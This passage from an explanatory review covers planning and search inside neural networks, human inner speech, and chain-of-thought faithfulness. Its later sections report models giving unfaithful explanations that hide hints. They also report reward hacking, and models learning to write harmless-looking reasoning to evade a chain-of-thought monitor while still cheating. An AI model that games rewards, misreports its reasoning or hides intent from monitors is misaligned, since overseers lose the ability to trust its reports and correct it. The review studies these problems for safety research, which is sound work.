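The two groups agree that the network has plans and that these affect its moves, but they disagree about how it arrives at them. Bush and colleagues describe a process that resembles *parallel bidirectional search*, in which paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in several places at once. In some examples, the network appeared to drop a direct but blocked route in favour of a longer one, or to assign a box to a different target. They interpret these changes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

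Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the network probably does not search in their sense. They saw plans change but found no coexisting plans and no mechanism for comparing the values of plans. A probe for the value of each plan failed. The benefit of extra thinking also did not correlate with how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine in the same puzzle. They had low confidence in this conclusion because a failed probe may only mean that the network stores the information in another form.

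A later study by some of the same researchers narrows the disagreement. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels represent future moves directly. One channel might be active on every square from which the network will push a box to the right. The connections between channels build a plan as follows:

1. Features of the board activate the channels on squares near boxes and targets.
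2. Other connections extend these beginnings one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity. The connections that extend a path also carry this activity back along it, which erases the blocked part and lets another route develop.
4. If two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

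In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one displaced the other within two steps. Removing the connections between the two directions kept both routes active. Competing plans therefore exist side by side, contrary to the earlier study's finding.

The remaining question is whether the network compares the values of the paths. A path's activity acts partly like a value, because targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it. But it does not reflect the path's length, even though every step lowers the score. Shorter paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

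The Sokoban network's method is similar enough to breadth-first search that "search" seems a reasonable description, as long as the word does not imply an explicit comparison of rewards. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, also finds the shortest route by extending all routes at the same rate and stopping when one reaches the target, without calculating a value for each route. The strict definition excludes the network because it does not select the plan with the highest predicted reward, but that definition may be too narrow.

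### What a pause is evidence of

A pause can result from planning, but also from hesitation, a closer look at the surroundings, an imposed delay or an unsolvable puzzle. It is evidence of planning if activity during the pause represents future actions, these representations improve as the pause goes on, and changing them changes what the agent does next. The Sokoban network meets all three conditions. For rats, the first is well supported, and successive replays provide some support for the second.

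The main gap is evidence that a rat follows the content of its sweeps. Damaging a rat's hippocampus is comparable to switching off the Sokoban network's path channels, which reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 58%. Both show only that a component matters. An experimenter would have to alter a sweep, for example so that it ended at a reward on the wrong side, and see whether the rat went there. Even then, showing that the rat searches would require a further test of whether its choice depends on comparing the two sides.

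Likewise, the absence of a pause is poor evidence against planning. Kay and colleagues recorded hippocampal activity that alternated between possible paths while the rat was still moving. The Sokoban network's plan also grew during play, by about two squares per step while the network moved in circles and by about 1.4 on other steps.

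## Lookahead inside a single pass of a network

The Sokoban network can gain computing time by walking in circles, but a network that has to answer in a single *forward pass* (one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers) can't gain extra time. Leela Chess Zero's policy network answers in one forward pass when it plays without search. Researchers have looked inside it for signs that it works out later moves before it rates the first one. They have asked the same question about language models, which run one forward pass for each *token* (a word or part of a word) they write.

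### How many steps a forward pass allows

The version of Leela's network that these researchers studied is a transformer with 15 layers. It holds a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists in two stages. In the *attention* stage, 24 components called *heads* pass information between squares. In the *feed-forward* stage, the network processes each square's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network uses the numbers for the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on to compute the probability of that move.

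A network does all the calculations within a layer at once, so it could examine all 30 legal moves of a typical position in the same layer. But a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. If the network calculated a line of play move by move and each move took two layers, 15 layers would be enough for only seven moves, whereas a search program could continue to the tenth move if the position required it.

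Association does not have this limit. A network trained on many games in which a certain sacrifice led to checkmate could learn to associate the board pattern directly with the final move. Evidence that a network represents a distant move therefore does not show that it calculated the moves in between.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar objection to language models from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This is a good argument against long calculations in one pass, but a fixed number of layers still allows short ones. A language model also keeps its internal activity from earlier tokens, so a later pass can use what an earlier one worked out.

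### Three tests on Leela's network

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a smaller version does not, since these are the most likely to require lookahead. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

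The first test was *activation patching*, a causal intervention that copies internal activity from one run of the network into another:

1. The researchers alter the board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They select alterations that strongly affect Leela's choice but barely affect the smaller network's.
2. They run the network on the altered board and save its activity.
3. They run it on the original board, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
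4. If the probability of the right move falls, that square held information the network needed.

The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in the last layers. In the middle layers, the landing square of the *third* move was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Outside these three squares, patching the most important square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

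In the second test, Jenner and colleagues examined how this information reaches the first move. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). They set the strength of this connection to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, where a fall of 1.5 is equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. The researchers also found 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They suggest that the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do from the square it will reach on the third move.

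In the third test, a probe predicted with 92% accuracy the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe used only the network's activity for the starting position.

These results come from puzzles that the researchers selected because lookahead was likely to help. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

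### As far as the seventh move

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines. The fifth move influenced the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe could predict the landing square of the seventh move, the player's fourth, with low accuracy, though better than on a network with random weights. The accuracy may be low because the seventh move is close to the limit of what 15 layers can calculate, or because it seldom matters for choosing the first.

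Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the network handles the types differently. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When all three squares differ, no single head has a strong effect. The network's lookahead is therefore less uniform than that of a search program, which applies one procedure to every position.

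Probes can read the opponent's moves from the network's activity, but patching the squares where those moves land has no clear effect unless one of the player's own moves lands there too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most puzzles, or that removing the best reply may not make the player's first move look any worse. The second explanation makes sense, because a sacrifice looks even better if the opponent has no good answer.

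### Whether Leela's network plans or searches

In puzzles with sacrifices, the network represents the third move in advance, and changing that representation changes its choice of first move. The first and third moves therefore count as a plan.

To count as search, the network would also have to compare several lines. Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line in each puzzle, but Cruz studied alternative lines in another 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares that matter for one of two lines often made the network choose the first move of the other, so it apparently represents more than one possible future. But two learned patterns that each support a different move would produce the same result, even if the network never compared where the lines lead. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the network searches.

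A sceptic could explain even the plan itself by association. The network may have learned "sacrifice on g6, rook to h4" as one unit, much as a chess master recalls a familiar group of pieces. The researchers chose altered boards whose differences the smaller network's associations mostly missed, which makes the simplest form of this explanation less likely. However, a larger network can learn more precise associations, so the tests do not rule out this explanation.

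### Forgotten puzzles

A network may find the right continuation and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what Leela's network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They adapted a method called the *logit lens*, removing what the later layers contribute and passing the remaining activity to the output stage.

The layers are numbered from 0 to 14. The network's rating was 993 after layer 5 and 1082 after layer 10, but it reached 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after the last layer. Much of the improvement therefore comes after information about the third move has reached the first. The middle layers may also contain more than this method can detect, because training fitted the output stage only to the last layer.

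In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This requirement makes it unlikely that an intermediate layer found the first move by luck.

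All three of Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was evidently still looking ahead. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and removing the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of cases. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

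The forgotten moves were mostly aggressive. The winning line included a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. Almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A one-move search using the network's own values would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes.

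To see why the network drops these moves, Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's preferences with Stockfish 8's formulas for king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers then *steered* the network by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. At layer 13, a pattern that made the opponent's threats count for less recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

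They had chosen this setting on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it solved 519 additional puzzles and lost 129. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so steering does more than restore answers the network had already found. Since the winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, any push towards attack will correct some wrong answers. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles and the much smaller effect of random patterns still support the explanation that caution displaced the right move.

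Leela's training objective does not explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran its training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The positions probably never occurred in training, and caution is usually sensible in ordinary games. The last layer adds about 600 rating points overall, even though it makes the network get these puzzles wrong.

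Finding a lookahead mechanism is therefore not enough to predict what a network will do. In one forgotten checkmate, removing the connection in layer 12 lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Lookahead was supporting the right move, but other influences outweighed it, and a researcher would also need to know how strong those influences are. Conversely, an observer who saw only the network's answers might wrongly conclude that it could not find the checkmate.

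The same pattern appears in several versions of Leela's network, but Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one. They also did not identify exactly how the late layers implement the preference for safety.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In a rhyming couplet, the first line determines the sound that the second must end with, but not the words that come before it. A language model could choose the rhyming word early and write towards it, or start the second line and look for a rhyme at the end.

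In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied lookahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model wrote the second line, its activity contained *features* for "rabbit" and "habit". Features are patterns of activity that each correspond to one concept. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word, even though it doesn't rhyme.

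The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", so the intended ending influenced the whole line. However, Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence is a few examples from a model that outside researchers cannot examine.

### Planning and improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues turned this idea into a general test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). A feature counts as planning for a later word if it promotes that word and passes a suppression test. Suppressing the feature early must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. If a feature affects the later word only immediately before the model writes it, the model is *improvising*.

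Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no planning behind this rhyme, so a correct rhyme is poor evidence that a model plans. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where information about sound combined with the idea of compulsion from the first line.

The same model did meet the criteria in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the "1" appeared. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never specified what to sort by.

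A sceptic could argue that this feature represents part of the instructions, "by the second element", and not a future token. A similar objection applies to another example, in which the model wrote a formula containing a "2". The earliest feature that the test identified as a plan for this number was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The model had done very little processing by then, so it is hard to believe that it had already worked out the formula.

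### Size thresholds in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task requires a model to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after that is "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a".

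Suppressing features for words such as "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. In cases where the model had failed, multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which apparently had the beginnings of the mechanism.

The model might have learned "an accountant" as one phrase, in which case it would not need a plan to produce "an". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also match "is" or "are" to a number that comes later in the sentence, as in "there is 1 dog left", where a memorized phrase is a less plausible explanation.

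Couplets produced less evidence of planning. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the model used the new sound about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. But the words before the rhyme fit the new sound no better than the original words did. The model typically starts the second line with little preparation and retrieves the required sound from the first line as it nears the end of the second. In a minority of couplets, it seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

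Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of the first line, using the average difference in activity between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In one case, the end of the second line changed from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

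Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters, though weaker in small models.

Maar and colleagues count any measurable preparation for a rhyme as planning, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for preparation strong enough to make a new rhyme easier to complete. The two studies also changed the models' activity in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their method missed some rhyme features. The model size at which planning begins therefore depends partly on the test.

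### Information a model stores but does not use

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned rhyme was present at the line break, after the first line's last word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a planned rhyme at the same position in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at the words that followed.

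They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They replaced the activity at one position with activity from a similar line that ended in a different sound, and counted how often the model's rhyme changed to that sound.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
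| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other models, the line break may contain the rhyme because attention copied it from the word before. These models use the first line's last word when they generate the rhyme, so a researcher with only the probe results would have wrongly concluded that they had planned the rhyme at the line break.

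In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are uncertain, but steering produced the same pattern. Maar and colleagues also found that the line break mattered in both Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B.

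Patching the last word has a large effect in most models, but it changes the model's record of the sound it has to match, so a model that improvises would also switch to the new rhyme. A causal effect is therefore evidence of planning only if the patched activity represents something the model has yet to write and also shapes the words leading up to it.

### How far ahead language models plan

Most of these plans are short. Ma and Rui also tested probes on ordinary text, and the probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies would.

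In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, write sequences of 60 random human heights. Predictions based on the models' internal activity were most accurate for the next few numbers and much less accurate for numbers further ahead. Later in a sequence, predictions eight tokens ahead became much more accurate. Yan and colleagues suggest that models plan more consistently once they are continuing their own text instead of a person's.

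But these predictions involve no causal intervention. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the later numbers even though the model can write them without planning. The height sequences could have become easier to predict for a similar reason if the models fell into repeating patterns.

Claude's "rabbit" and the Qwen-3 models' "accountant" come closer to a plan, because a representation of a later word influences the words before it. In each case, though, the model represents only one future word, not a sequence. Claude had two candidate words active at once, which resembles the start of a search, but nobody has shown that it compared the lines they would lead to.

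Association can explain some of the remaining evidence. If couplets with rhymes in "-ight" often mention gold or stars, a model could learn to use those words after a line ending in that sound without having chosen "light" or "night". This would account for much of what Maar and colleagues observed, since they steered towards a whole family of rhymes. The explanation is less convincing for Claude, where "rabbit" and "habit" share a sound and suppressing the feature for one of them changed the phrase before the rhyme.

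## Inner speech and chain-of-thought reasoning

In a single forward pass, language models mostly prepare only a word or a short phrase. Many can do more by first writing a *chain of thought*, text that they then condition on when they answer. People do something that looks similar when they talk themselves through a task, aloud or silently. In both cases, the words could contribute to the thinking or merely accompany it.

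### From conversation to inner speech

*Inner speech* is the experience of language without audible speech. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, regarded it as ordinary speech that grows quieter until it is silent. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky disagreed. In his account, which Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, review along with the later evidence, it begins as conversation with other people:

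1. A caregiver guides a child through a task with questions and instructions.
2. The child starts to give similar instructions to itself aloud, which psychologists call *private speech*.
3. The child stops saying the words aloud, and the conversation continues internally.

Speech also gets shorter as it becomes internal, because the speaker already knows the topic, and its words pick up private associations. The word "interview", for example, can stand for an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare. Charles Fernyhough later proposed that people normally use this condensed form and return to full sentences when they are stressed or a task is hard.

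Later research mostly supports Vygotsky's claim that private speech helps children control what they do, and links private speech to task difficulty and performance. But adults also talk to themselves aloud, so inner speech, the third stage, does not fully replace private speech, the second. A child who works in silence may be using inner speech the whole time, so private speech is an unreliable measure of inner speech.

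### Blocking the inner voice

Psychologists can interfere with inner speech by having people repeat a word or recite the days of the week while doing another task, a method called *articulatory suppression*. A comparison group usually taps a foot or finger instead, to show how distracting any second task would be.

Suppressing inner speech reliably makes it harder to switch between tasks. People who alternate between addition and subtraction are slower than people who do only one of them, and having to talk at the same time increases this difference. The increase is smaller if the page shows which operation comes next, but it doesn't depend on how hard the sums are. In a related experiment, suppression slowed people when the cue was only the letter "S", but not when it was the whole word "SHAPE". People apparently use inner speech to remind themselves what to do when the task doesn't make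 it clear.

*Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* reports that, in most studies, articulatory suppression slows people throughout a block of mixed tasks rather than specifically when the task switches. This also suggests that inner speech serves as a reminder, since people have to keep both tasks in mind the whole time. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes a card-sorting experiment in which people who had to keep talking went on using an old rule after it had changed, while people who listened for tones did not.

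The results for planning are mixed. In "tower" puzzles, where people move rings between poles to reach a given arrangement, one study found that adults needed more moves under suppression, and another found no effect. Performance depended more on memory for spatial positions than on memory for words, which makes sense for a spatial puzzle. Logical reasoning is a better test because its premises are sentences, but verbal interference generally harms it no more than spatial interference does.

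These negative results are limited because repeating a word occupies the speech production system but may leave condensed inner speech partly intact. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* also points out that researchers use many different suppression tasks, so studies that disagree may have blocked different things.

### How often people talk to themselves

Estimates of how often people use inner speech depend heavily on the method. In an early study, students who filled in a short questionnaire whenever a beeper sounded reported an inner monologue about three quarters of the time. Russell Hurlburt instead trains people to describe only the last second or two before the beep, then interviews them in detail. With this method, called *descriptive experience sampling*, inner speech appears in about 20–25% of samples.

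The training may correct people's assumption that they think in words, but the interviews could also shape what they report. Some of Hurlburt's participants describe definite thoughts that involve no words or images. If these descriptions are accurate, people can be aware of thinking without being aware of inner speech.

People also differ in how much inner speech they report. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little did worse on a verbal memory test and had more trouble judging whether words rhyme. The two groups did not differ in task switching, although suppression studies suggest they would.

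One explanation is that people with little inner speech have had years to find substitutes, whereas suppression suddenly removes a familiar tool. Some participants reported tapping a different finger for each task (University of Copenhagen, 2024). But with groups of this size, a study would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so it could have missed a modest disadvantage.

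Researchers dispute whether anyone completely lacks inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the memory and rhyming results but argues that they do not show that some people have no inner speech. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* treats the absence of inner speech as an experience rather than a construct. On that view, careful descriptions of individual moments would be better evidence than test scores.

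### Reasoning after the loss of language

People with *aphasia* have lost some or all of their language, usually after a stroke. In 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used such cases to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that most reasoning does not need it. In a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, three men with severe aphasia could no longer use word order to work out who had done what to whom. They could still solve subtraction problems, where the order of the numbers matters, and evaluate expressions with brackets.

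*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* examined two people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. Neither could name any pictures aloud, but both could still judge whether a pictured event was plausible. Similarly, in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, researchers used magnetic pulses to inhibit part of Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, in healthy people. The pulses impaired their reasoning about the structure of sentences but not their logical deduction.

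*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports more mixed results from a larger group of patients, who took a card-sorting test with six possible categories. Patients with severe comprehension problems completed one category at most, while 70% of all patients completed at least two. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well. Patients with severe comprehension loss may also have had damage to other brain regions needed for reasoning. However, suppressing inner speech disrupts card sorting in healthy people too, so the loss of verbal reminders may have contributed directly.

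People who have trouble speaking may still have inner speech. In the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they still used it often. People who lose language as adults learned arithmetic and logic while they still had it, so although their cases show what people can do without language, they don't show what people could have learned without it.

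In human deliberation, language seems to help mainly by keeping a rule, an order of steps or a list of words in mind when nothing in the surroundings does so. People can reason deductively, plan spatially and understand events without it. A language model depends on words in a way that people do not, because of how it computes.

### What each written token adds

After each forward pass, a language model adds the new token to its input and runs again. Suppose it is asked to start with 7 and then repeat three steps 30 times: square the number, add 1, and keep the last two digits. The first results are 50, 1, 2, 5 and 26.

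If each round takes two layers and the model has 40, one forward pass can complete at most 20 rounds. A model that writes down each result has to complete only one round at a time, so it can continue as long as it has room to write. Over 200 tokens, a calculation can pass through up to 200 × 40 = 8,000 layers in sequence.

In a standard transformer, each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but a high layer's output can return to the first layer only through the written token. This limits how much information can return, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

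The text also serves as a memory. The eighth result in the example is 1, the same as the second, so the results repeat every six rounds. A model that can read all its earlier results can detect this repetition and answer 77 without calculating the rest.

The main difference between inner speech and chain-of-thought reasoning is that a person can keep working on a problem without producing a word, because activity in the brain can circulate. An ordinary transformer has to write text to carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than its layers allow. The Sokoban network is like the brain in this respect, because it passes its internal activity from one step to the next.

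### When meaningless tokens are enough

Some of the benefit of a chain of thought does not come from its content. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models to produce filler such as a row of dots. The models solved problems with the filler that they had failed without it. In other research, a model that had learned to use special "pause" tokens did better on several tasks when they were added.

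Filler tokens can help because each one gives the network another column of computation that runs in parallel with the others. In one of Pfau's tasks, the network must determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It can check many triples at once because no check depends on another. Filler would not help in the same way with the 30 rounds of squaring, where each round needs the previous result. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry that result back to the first layer.

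A model can also feed back its *hidden state*, the full list of numbers from its last layer, as its next input instead of a token. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model, GPT-2, to do this with a method called Coconut. On logic problems that require searching through a network of facts, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 78% for written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 43% for written reasoning. The researchers suggest that a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written sentence commits the model to one.

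| What the model produces before its answer | Extra parallel computation | Extra serial steps | Content that people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | no |
| Filler tokens | yes | no | no |
| Written reasoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden states | yes | yes | no |

Barez and colleagues cite research in which models trained on random or corrupted reasoning performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The extra tokens may have mattered more than their meaning in those tasks, or the models may have learned to ignore the text. Neither explanation would work for a long calculation in which each line depends on the result of the one before.

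### Mistaken explanations in people and models

Even if a model's text helps it reach an answer, the text may not accurately describe how it did so. Psychologists had already found this problem in people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory, much as an outside observer would.

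Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in 2023. They reordered the options in example questions so that the right answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question. Accuracy fell by up to 36% across a set of tasks, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

Later tests put the answer directly in the prompt. Suppose a model never chooses C on 100 questions, but chooses it on 40 of them when the prompt hints that the answer is C. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found a rate of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

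The rates depend on the test. James Chua and Owain Evans found that the same DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. Such training therefore seems to help, though far from completely. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, because a model may leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly.

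Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps appeared to lead to 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value that would give that answer. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of about that size. When asked how, it described the school method of carrying digits.

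Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Gemini failed this test when it claimed to have read a poem aloud several times while revising it. It did better when asked whether its *temperature*, the setting for how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. In one example it correctly answered "low" because its recent text had been consistent, but it failed at a high setting. The model could judge its temperature only from its output, which is how Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their own behavior.

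### What counts as a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought *faithful* if the written steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else, the text includes every important cause of the answer, and the steps follow the appropriate standards of reasoning. They do not require the text to describe every internal calculation.

Researchers can test the first condition by editing the text. In one example, researchers asked a model for the square root of 144, and its reasoning included the step "144 = 12 × 12". When they deleted the step, the model still answered 12, presumably because it had memorized the result. In another example, a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The correction must have come from computation that was not in the text.

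Editing the reasoning can also mislead, because a model that has never seen reasoning with a line missing may give a strange answer just because the input is unusual, even if it didn't need that line. The first condition is also most likely to fail on easy questions, such as finding the square root of 144, which a model may be able to do in one pass without the steps. The model does need the steps when a problem takes 30 rounds and it has to use the result of each one.

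### Reading the text to catch misbehaviour

A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete, because a single mention of misbehavior is enough for a monitor to detect it. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task that requires 20 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of mentioning the cheating. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

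Text also has an advantage over probes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if we find the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a network, we still don't know whether it represents an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. Even if we find a complete statement, we don't know whether the system treats it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Sentences usually make these distinctions, so a faithful chain of thought would be close to the log of an AI system's thoughts that Chalmers wants researchers to build.

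In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitoring a model's written reasoning could reveal *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. When they also penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to write harmless-looking text and kept cheating. Training can therefore hide the behaviour without stopping it. But Scott Emmons and colleagues argued the same year that models have difficulty evading a monitor when the harmful task is so complex that they need to write out their reasoning to do it.

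The text is thus better evidence of misbehavior than of good behavior. If a model writes that it will tamper with a test and then does so, the developer has important evidence of what it intended. If it writes nothing suspicious, it may have behaved well or found a shortcut that needed no writing. Monitoring can also become less useful from one model to the next. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was less monitorable. A monitor that worked on an older model therefore needs to be tested again on a newer one.

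Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7% rely on the text as an account of the model's actual computation in their methods or safety claims. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. A language model did most of the classification from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate. Barez and colleagues still recommend reading chains of thought, but checking them separately before using them as explanations.

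### Whether written reasoning is search

A chain of thought can contain a search, as in the chess network that Schultz and colleagues trained to write out its analysis. It can also contain a plan made without comparing options, such as a list of steps that the model then carries out. Or it can be a routine that resembles deliberation, as when a model writes "let me check this" and approves its first answer. A researcher cannot distinguish these cases by the wording alone, and would have to change the value that the model wrote for one option and see whether its choice changed.

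Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that human deliberation is "a specific, learned habit of thought", not the work of a separate system. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. Quick judgement and slow thought come from the same network and differ only in the length of the chain of completions. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The answer "10 cents" comes to mind but conflicts with "the bat costs a dollar more", which leaves the next step uncertain. A person who has learned to respond to such uncertainty by writing out the equations will reach 5 cents.

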